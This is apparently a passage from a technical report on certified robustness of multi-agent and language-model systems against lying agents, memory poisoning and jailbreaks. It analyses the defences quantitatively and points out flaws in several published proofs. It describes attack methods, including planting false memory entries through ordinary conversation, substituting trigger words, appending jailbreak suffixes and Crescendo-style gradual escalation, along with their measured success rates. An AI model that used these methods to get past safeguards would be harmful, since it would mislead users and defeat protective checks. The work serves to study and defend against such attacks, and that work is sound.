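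For a single round, the single-agent theorem guarantees that no decision in the network changes if every radius exceeds δ_max√k, where k is the largest number of malicious neighbours that any agent has. This condition does not depend on the share of malicious agents. Suppose every radius is 0.12 and each lie has a size of 0.1. If agents 3 and 8 lie, no agent hears more than one of them, so all decisions are safe. If agents 3 and 5 lie, the share is still 20%, but agent 4 hears both and receives a perturbation of size 0.141, which its certificate does not cover. If every radius were above 0.141, all ten agents could over-report by 0.1 in the same round without changing a decision.

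Over many rounds, the drift sets the limit. If a share s of the agents over-reports by d for T rounds, the average state rises by 2sdT/3. To keep this below an acceptable error e, the share must satisfy

s < 3e/(2dT).

The tolerable share does fall as the lies grow, as Hu and colleagues suggest, but the radius plays no part and the number of rounds does. With e and d both equal to 0.1, the limit is 15% for 10 rounds and 5% for 30, which is less than one agent in the ring. (All this assumes lies of limited size. Agents that can send anything need a different kind of limit.)

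### Keeping every decision in a run unchanged

One sound way to combine agents' certificates is to use the smallest radius as the radius for the whole group. Mu and colleagues do this for teams of game-playing agents. If nine agents have a radius of 0.15 and one has 0.03, the team's joint action is guaranteed to stay the same only while the perturbation of each agent's input is smaller than 0.03.

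The same idea works over time. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. It calculates a radius for the action at each step of a run. If every perturbation is smaller than the smallest radius, no action changes. The first action is the same as without an attack, so the agent faces the same situation at the second step, and so on to the end. This requires a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

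The argument fails for the drifting ring because an agent's number changes even when its region does not. A designer can fix this by having each agent vote on a region and then adopt the region's midpoint as its state. A perturbation within the radius then does not change the agent's state, so perturbations do not accumulate.

But rounding to midpoints can also prevent consensus. Suppose there are five regions with midpoints 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the ten agents hold 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 around the ring. Each agent's average falls in the region it already occupies, so no agent ever changes its value. Narrower regions allow closer agreement but have smaller radii.

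A single step with a small radius can leave a whole run without a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate larger radii within which the action must be one of the best two, the best three and so on. They follow every run that these actions allow and take the lowest total reward as the guarantee. The number of runs can double with every uncertain decision, so ten such decisions in the ring could require 1,024 runs.

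Mu and colleagues adapt this search to teams, but their version appears to have a gap. It uses the radius within which an agent's two most frequent actions keep a combined majority of the votes. An attack within that radius could leave those two actions with 26% and 25%, and a third action could then win with 49%.

### Certifying the outcome of a run

Many individual decisions hardly matter. In the video game Pong, a player can move the wrong way while the ball is far off and still win the point. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certify the total reward and allow single actions to change. Their agent takes no votes. It adds one draw of noise to each observation and acts on the result. The defender plays the whole game many times without an attacker and estimates the probability p of a good outcome, such as a reward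 above some threshold. Under attack, the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

B is the attacker's total budget, the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the run. This is the shifted-probability bound for a single decision, applied to a whole run instead of one input.

The bound holds even if the attacker watches the game and adapts. This is surprising because later changes may then depend on earlier noise, so the attacked observations no longer follow the original distribution shifted by a fixed amount. The proof of a closely related theorem by Khilji and colleagues shows why adapting does not help. As in the single-input proof, the worst case is the best possible detector of the attack. This detector adds up one term per step, and the attacker can decide only how to divide a fixed total variance among the steps. Any unused budget can be assigned to an imaginary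 extra number that no agent reads, so the total stays fixed. The sum therefore follows the same bell curve as for a single change of size B, however the attacker divides the budget.

In one-round Pong (about 100 steps) and a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended agents achieved under an actual attack. The guarantees did not extend well to full games of Pong. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) confirm that the certified reward falls quickly towards zero as the budget grows. Their method, which trains agents directly for a larger radius, achieved up to twice the certified reward of earlier methods.

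The method gives a small attack budget for the averaging ring. Each agent adds one draw of noise to each of its three inputs per round, and a run is good if the group's average, initially 0.50, lies between 0.4 and 0.6 after 30 rounds. Each draw moves the average by one thirtieth of its amount, and a run contains 900 draws, so the noise alone gives the final average a standard deviation of σ. With σ = 0.05, 95.4% of unattacked runs are good. At least half of runs remain good under any attack with a total budget of up to 0.085.

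Agent 3's lies are far larger, with 60 false reports, each off by 0.1, for a budget of 0.1 × √60 = 0.775. The bound then guarantees practically nothing, and only about 2% of the runs would in fact be good. The bound can also be very cautious, because it has to hold against an attacker who spreads the budget over all 900 inputs, including the agents' own states. A single round of over-reporting has a size of 0.141, which is more than the certificate covers, although it moves the average by less than 0.01.

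If the designer knows only a limit ε on the perturbation at each step, the total perturbation over H steps can reach ε√H. Wu and colleagues use this bound to guarantee a minimum median reward. With 30 steps and ε equal to a tenth of σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 29th percentile of rewards without an attack. With ε equal to σ, the guaranteed reward is so low that only about one unattacked run in 46 million would fall below it.

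### Several noisy copies per step

In Hu and colleagues' system, agents query their models many times per update. Khilji and colleagues count a step's squared perturbation once for every independent noisy copy. With 100 copies per update, the certified total budget for the whole run is therefore a tenth of what it would be with one copy and the same p. Voting usually makes the outcome steadier, which raises p and may recover some of the loss.

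The copies can also share most of their noise. Khilji and colleagues drew four strongly correlated copies that counted as only 1.05 independent copies. They tested three controllers for simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. A program checked the proposed movements in order and used the first that passed. A run counted as safe if the robot incurred no penalty before reaching the goal or completing 500 steps.

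With noise of about 0.2, each controller was guaranteed to stay safe with a probability above one half against any attack with a total budget of up to 0.02. An attacker who spreads this budget evenly over 500 steps has 0.0009 per step. Only 59 to 107 of the 256 runs in each test reached the goal without a penalty, and most of the safe runs ran out of time. The attack in this theorem shifts the controller's proposed movement, not its observations, so in the ring it would correspond to tampering with an agent's answer before the noise is added.

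### Three hundred decisions and one failure probability

Ten agents make 300 decisions in 30 rounds. If each certificate has a chance of up to α = 0.001 of being false, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 30%, or 26% if the failures are independent. Dividing α by 300, to about 0.0000033 per decision, keeps the chance for the whole run to at most 0.001. This holds even though later inputs depend on earlier decisions, provided the agents draw fresh noise for each decision.

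The correction has a fairly small effect on the certified radius. With 100 unanimous answers, the largest radius falls from 1.50σ to 1.18σ, and 183 unanimous answers restore it to 1.50σ. If the agents also certify the verified reports from their neighbours, the run contains 900 smoothed answers, and the largest radius with 100 queries is 1.14σ.

Mu and colleagues consider dividing α too strict for large teams. They instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of issued certificates that are false, and give less weight to agents whose actions hardly affect the team. At their level of 1%, about three of 300 certificates could be false on average. This may be acceptable when comparing training methods. But one false certificate can invalidate the argument that a whole run stays unchanged, so the stricter division is the right choice for that argument.

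Certifying the outcome of a run avoids the problem, because the designer makes only one statistical estimate. With one model call per update, a run of the ring takes 300 calls, so 256 test runs take 76,800. Certifying every decision with 183 queries, by contrast, takes about 55,000 calls for each run in actual use.

### Which conditions language-model agents meet

Language-model agents easily meet some of the conditions. The theorems for whole runs treat agents as black boxes and allow random answers. They also allow agents to have a memory, since behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far. Hallucinations by honest agents are part of the network's normal behaviour. They lower p but, however large, do not count towards the attacker's budget.

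Memory can let messages bypass the noise. An agent has no guarantee if it adds noise to a report but keeps the original in its conversation history, because the model can read the original later. *SMSR* (2026) describes agents that save an entry to permanent memory after each interaction and retrieve similar entries in later sessions, including sessions with other users. A false message could therefore return long after the run that the designer certified.

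Adding fresh noise every time an agent rereads a message is also a poor solution, because 30 readings at σ = 0.1 reveal as much as one reading at σ = 0.018, by the composition rule of Lyu and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues faced the same problem because their agents looked at several recent frames of a game at once. They added noise to each frame once and kept the noisy version. Communicating agents can do the same by storing only the noisy message.

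Other conditions depend on the deployment. The models, prompts and typical starting values must match those in the test runs, which is hard to ensure if a provider updates a rented model. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker chooses each change before the agent draws its noise and does not affect the agents in any other way. An attacker who adds a sentence to a report violates this last condition, and noise on the numbers does not protect against instructions in the text. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) lists certified defences for text and finds that they all cover only a single turn of conversation.

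The hardest condition to meet is limiting how much the attacker can change the reports in total. A sensor's accuracy can justify a limit for each report, but the total grows with the square root of the number of reports. An attacker who has taken over an agent can change its reports by any amount, unless the receivers reject reports that differ too much from what they can check themselves.

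## What can be certified when a message is wholly false or written in words?

A certified radius in Euclidean distance is of little use against an attacker who controls agent 3, because a single false report can differ from the true one by up to 1. With a hundred queries, the certified radius is at most 1.5σ, so covering a false report of that size would take a noise level of about 0.67. That much noise would hide the differences of a few hundredths that the agents are trying to settle.

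Text has a further problem because words are not points on a scale. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, as when "hold your position" becomes "leave your position". A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a defender with access to the model could add Gaussian noise to the embeddings. The usual theorem would then give a valid radius, but it would measure distance between embeddings, not the number of words changed.

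To cover every replacement of one word, the certified radius would have to exceed D, the distance between the two embeddings furthest apart. With 100 queries, this requires a σ of at least D/1.5. At that noise level, even the best possible test would confuse those two words 23% of the time, given only one noisy embedding. The model has to distinguish tens of thousands of words, most of them closer together. An inserted word is even harder to cover because it shifts every later word to a new position, which changes many embeddings at once.

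### Leaving items out instead of adding noise

In ablation, the defender runs the agent many times, each time on a randomly chosen part of its input, such as two messages out of eight or 20 words out of 100, and takes a vote. The certified radius r is a number of items rather than a distance, and the decision holds as long as the attacker has corrupted no more than r items, however badly. The share of items left out acts like σ. Leaving out more allows a larger radius but gives the agent less information. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed the method for images in 2020.

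The proof is shorter than the one for Gaussian noise. Suppose the input has n items, each run uses k of them, and the attacker changes r. A sample without any changed item is exactly what it would have been without the attack, so f answers it in the same way. The share of such clean samples is

ρ = (number of ways to choose k of the n − r unchanged items) / (number of ways to choose k of all n items).

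Only the remaining samples, a share of 1 − ρ, can change their votes. In the worst case they all move from the leader to the runner-up, so the leader stays ahead if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

The left side can't exceed 1. A certificate is therefore possible only if more than half of the samples are clean.

### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, apply ablation to whole messages. Their method, the Ablated Message Ensemble, has two phases:

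1. During training, the agent learns to act on its own observations and k randomly chosen messages.
2. In use, it works out an answer for every possible subset of k messages. If the answers come from a fixed list of actions, it takes the most frequent one. If they are numbers, it takes the median.

Suppose an agent receives eight reports. Six are true (0.44, 0.46, 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.56), with an average of 0.50, and two are lies of 1.00. The agent averages the reports in each subset and returns the median of these averages.

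| Messages per subset | Number of subsets | Clean subsets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 75% | 0.520 |
| 2 | 28 | 54% | 0.540 |
| 3 | 56 | 36% | 0.653 |
| 8 (no ablation) | 1 | 0% | 0.625 |

If more than half of the subsets are clean, the median must lie between the lowest and highest answers from clean subsets. Lies can move it as far as the edge of that range. With subsets of three, most contain a lie, and the median is worse than the plain average of all eight reports.

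When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, it counts votes. Two false messages affect 13 of the 28 pairs, so at least one pair of true messages supports any action with 14 or more votes. The agent can check this count itself, but it must still assume that no more than two messages are false.

This guarantee is weaker than the Gaussian theorem's, because the attack may still change which of several supported actions wins. To guarantee an unchanged decision, the lead must exceed 26 votes (twice 13), which requires a unanimous vote among the 28 pairs. With single messages, seven votes out of eight are enough. The weaker guarantee suits a car that would be safe at any speed the true messages suggest, but it suits a drone less well if some true messages suggest passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right. With a language model, a hallucinated answer to a clean pair also counts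 as supported.

The method works only if fewer than half of the messages an agent receives are false. In the ring, each agent has only two neighbours, so a single liar controls half of its messages and the method cannot tolerate even one. An agent needs three neighbours to tolerate one liar and five to tolerate two.

Because the agent goes through every subset, the guarantee has no failure probability. This takes 28 model calls for pairs from eight messages and 36 for pairs from nine. Sun and colleagues also allow subsets to be selected at random, but this weakens the guarantee considerably when the clean majority is small. Five random pairs from the example have a clean majority only 57% of the time, whereas any five single messages include at least three true ones.

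Sun and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks that had learned by trial and error, not on language models. In one simulation, nine agents looked for food of their own colour and told one another what they had seen. In another, ten distributors shared what they knew about customer demand to decide how much of three products to stock. Some attackers followed simple rules, such as swapping the highest and lowest demand figures. Others learned which messages would do the most harm to a chosen victim.

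Under the strongest attacks, both undefended agents and agents trained against attackers sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. Agents that voted over pairs of messages earned about as much reward with one or two attackers as with none. They also did better than the others with three attackers, where the guarantee no longer applies. Without an attack, larger subsets of messages gave better results. A language model can read any number of messages, so it might not need the special training, but these experiments don't show how well one would decide from only two.

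The guarantee extends to a whole run if the vote is clear enough at every step. The total reward is then at least the lowest that the agent could earn, without an attack, by acting on one random subset at each step. This bound avoids adding up failure probabilities over hundreds of decisions. However, that minimum may be very low, and a limited number of test runs will tend to overstate it.

Sun and colleagues also suggest removing suspicious messages first, so that the agent can use larger subsets. If three of 29 messages are false, the agent can use subsets of at most five messages while keeping most subsets clean, meaning free of false messages. If it first removes one false message, it can use subsets of eight. But the test for suspicious messages has no guarantee. If the agent removes a true message by mistake, only 35% of the subsets of eight are clean, and the certificate is void.

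### Comparing neighbours over many rounds

Resilient consensus, a method from control theory, defends against wholly false values without noise or repeated queries. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives a version in which each agent uses only what it hears from its neighbours. The designer picks F, the maximum number of liars that any honest agent may have among its neighbours. In each round, an agent discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. The filter of Anand and Pappas belongs to the same family.

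The rule keeps honest agents within the range of their starting values. If a false value is higher than every honest value, only other false values can be higher than it. There are at most F false values in total, so the agent discards all those above the honest range. It does the same at the low end, so any false value it keeps is between honest ones.

This holds for any number of rounds, so it prevents the slow drift that certificates for single decisions allow. When agent 3 over-reported by 0.1 for 30 rounds, the group's average rose from 0.50 to 0.70. With F = 1, agents 2 and 4 would discard the false 0.60 each time, and every agent would stay at 0.50. If the honest agents start at different values, lying agents can still pull the group towards the highest or lowest of those values.

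Reaching agreement is harder, and it depends on who is connected to whom. In the ring, trimming can stop the group from converging. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that agreement is guaranteed if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group. When r is 2F + 1, some agent always receives more values from outside its group than it can discard.

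To tolerate one liar per neighbourhood, the network has to be 3-robust. The ring is only 1-robust, because if you cut it into two arcs of five agents, no agent has more than one neighbour in the other arc. Linking each agent to its three nearest neighbours on each side makes the network 3-robust, but linking it to only two on each side does not. Ten agents all connected to one another form a 5-robust network, which is enough to tolerate two liars per neighbourhood (F = 2).

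Many connections alone do not guarantee agreement. Suppose two groups of five agents are each fully connected, and each agent is also linked to one agent in the other group. If F = 1 and one group holds 0.3 while the other holds 0.7, every agent discards the only value it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree, even though no agent lies. The condition also cannot be relaxed much. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) notes that for every F, some 2F-robust network fails to reach consensus.

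A group can tolerate more liars if each liar has to tell all its neighbours the same thing. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the exact condition for tolerating up to F such liars in the whole network. The condition is a refined version of robustness that also counts how many agents have enough outside neighbours. Ten fully connected agents meet it for F = 4. If the four liars could tell each neighbour something different, they could keep three honest agents at 0.3 and the other three at 0.7 by sending each group its own value.

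These proofs assume that agents compute the exact average of the values left after trimming, but language models do this only approximately. A designer can have ordinary code compute the average instead. Clipping the model's answer to the range of the remaining values would also keep honest agents within their starting range, but the proof of agreement would no longer apply.

Lee and colleagues' filter for written answers relies on the same conditions on the network, but its protection also depends on how well the receiver can judge an answer.

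### False entries in memory

*SMSR* combines two defences against false messages that agents save to permanent memory. The first is a digital signature. A trusted server signs every entry that the agent saves in the normal way, and the agent ignores unsigned entries. In the tests, this stopped every attack that wrote false entries directly into the database. It does not stop a user who plants a false statement in an ordinary conversation, because the server signs that entry too. For the same reason, it would not stop a compromised agent with permission to write to the memory.

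The second defence is ablation. The agent retrieves the 20 stored entries closest to the question, draws five at random and answers from them. It does this five times, and a second language model, the judge, labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The agent returns an answer with the most frequent label.

If one of the 20 entries is false, a sample of five contains it with probability 1/4. The false answer needs at least three of the five runs to have a majority, and the chance that at least three samples contain the false entry is

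10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

The bound is therefore 10.4%, assuming that the model repeats the false statement every time it sees it. The bound rises to 40% with two false entries and 68% with three. With three, 60% of the samples contain a false entry, so more runs would raise the bound further. Smaller samples would lower it, since only 28% of two-entry samples would contain a false entry.

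*SMSR* tests this on questions about the rules of an invented company, such as how large an expense can be without needing special approval. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and each row of the table comes from 450 trials. Without a defence, attacks with one planted entry succeeded at least 93% of the time.

| Entries retrieved | False entries | Bound | Measured success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
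| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The measured rates are close to the bounds, so the false entry must have misled the model almost every time it was in the input. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote the false entry itself. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. A rival method, which has no certificate, compares the model's answer with the one it gives without its memory. This method did at least as well in the 20-entry test, at 3.8%.

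The proof has a gap, because the false answer can win without a majority. With seven runs, it wins with three votes if the correct answer gets two and other answers get two. With five runs, the false and correct answers can tie at two votes each, with one vote for another answer, and the rule may settle the tie in the attacker's favour. The agent can close the gap by accepting an answer only if more than half of the runs support it.

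The judge is a bigger difficulty, because it presumably had to have the right answer to recognise a malicious one about an invented company, and an agent that had the right answer would not need a vote. In real use, the agent would have to group answers by meaning instead. Counting identical wordings does not work, because honest answers vary in wording while the false answer tends to come out the same each time. In one test with 15 questions, the attack succeeded on 14 when the vote counted exact wordings and on two when it counted labels.

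Ablation also treats a lone true entry the same as a lone false one. If only one of the 20 entries records a fact, that entry appears in at least three of the five samples 10.4% of the time. The method therefore suits facts that several entries repeat. The share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%, but each figure appears to come from only 20 questions, so the difference is one answer.

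A bound of 10.4% per question is also much weaker than the 0.1% failure probability used for Gaussian certificates. If users ask ten questions that involve the false entry, the chance of at least one wrong answer can reach about two in three. Eleven runs per question would lower the bound to 3.4%. Each run takes two model calls, one for the answer and one for the judge, so the number of calls per question would rise from ten to 22.

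### Counting changed words

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply ablation to the words of a prompt to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into helping with a harmful request. Their method, certified semantic smoothing, keeps the system's own instructions whole and hides a random part of the user's tokens. It runs the model many times this way and takes the majority decision to refuse or comply.

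Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method that replaced the hidden words with a mask symbol. Cheng and colleagues instead block the model's attention to the hidden tokens, so the other tokens keep their positions and the input contains no unfamiliar symbol. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals. They also trained their model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to recognise harmful requests from incomplete prompts.

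Their proof leads to the condition given above, p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem as printed has 1 − 2ρ on the right-hand side, which is too lenient. Suppose the model sees 70% of the tokens in each sample, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, and always refuses unless it sees a certain trigger word. If an attacker replaces one word with the trigger, it appears in 70% of the samples, and the majority complies. The printed condition would still have certified the original unanimous refusal against this one-word change.

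At this setting, Cheng and colleagues report a median certified radius of 8 tokens and, in another test, an average of 14.6. The correct radius is zero. (With their 100,000 samples, even the printed condition could not certify more than seven tokens.)

The next table applies the correct condition to a 100-token message when every sample leads to the same answer. The last column shows the accuracy that Cheng and colleagues measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

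| Tokens kept | Radius from 100 queries (α = 0.001) | Radius from unlimited queries | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 34.2% |

With a guarantee against five changed tokens, the model therefore sees only a tenth of the text and does little better than guessing on MMLU. The loss of accuracy could be smaller for Cheng and colleagues' intended task, recognising harmful requests, which may need fewer words than answering an exam question.

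The measurements against actual attacks do not depend on the theorem. With 70% of the tokens kept, the success rate of one strong automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is good empirical protection, but it is not certified.

The proof also covers only replaced tokens. Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who can insert and delete tokens too, but an extra word near the start shifts all the later ones, so almost every position counts as changed. Many automated jailbreaks add text to the end of a prompt.

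An agent should react differently to the messages "hold your position" and "leave your position". If it does, no valid certificate can cover every one-word change to either message, and a better proof would not change this. Word-level certificates make sense only when the right answer depends on many words at once, such as whether a long report describes an emergency. They also assume that most of the message is genuine. If an attacker writes the whole message, only a comparison with other messages can help.

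### Conversations of several turns

Each new turn of a conversation gives an attacker another chance. If an agent stays safe in each turn with a probability of at least 0.95, whatever the attacker does within the permitted limits, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, over ten turns and about 0.21 over 30. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* proves that no better general bound exists, because in some systems the turns are independent and equally likely to be safe.

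To improve on the worst-case calculation, the paper assumes that conversations have some structure. It sorts similar conversation states into a few groups, then estimates the probability that a turn stays safe within its group and the probability that a move to another group is safe. If moves are rare, the product of these probabilities can be larger. For 20 turns, three of them moves between groups, probabilities of 0.98 within groups and 0.7 for moves give 0.24, compared with 0.12 if every turn has the worst-case value of 0.9.

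The attacker in this threat model may change up to five characters per turn in an expected message, for example by writing "lok" for "lock". For GPT-4o, now an old model, the reported bound is 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. Against random changes of this kind, GPT-4o stayed safe throughout 88% of five-turn conversations and 73% of ten-turn ones. For the older LLaMA 2, the bound falls from 0.36 at five turns to 0.02 at twenty. Calculating the bounds for one model takes about 2.5 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

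These numbers are estimates rather than certificates, because the theorem requires the probability of staying safe under the worst permitted change in the worst state of each group, and the paper estimates its inputs from 100 samples per group. If one change in a thousand always succeeded, 100 random changes would miss it about 90% of the time, but an attacker could search until they found it.

The reported bounds also conflict with the paper's formula. The formula combines the grouping with a second assumption, that the agent's distance from unsafe states rarely shrinks much in one turn. It multiplies the bound from grouping alone by factors of at most 1, so the result can't exceed that bound. For LLaMA 2 at five turns, however, the paper reports 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for grouping alone.

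A persuasive attacker does not need to change any characters. The paper also tests a simplified version of the Crescendo attack, which moves step by step from harmless questions to a harmful request. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of these five-turn conversations. The reported bound of 0.55 does not apply to them, because it covers only small changes to the spelling of expected messages.
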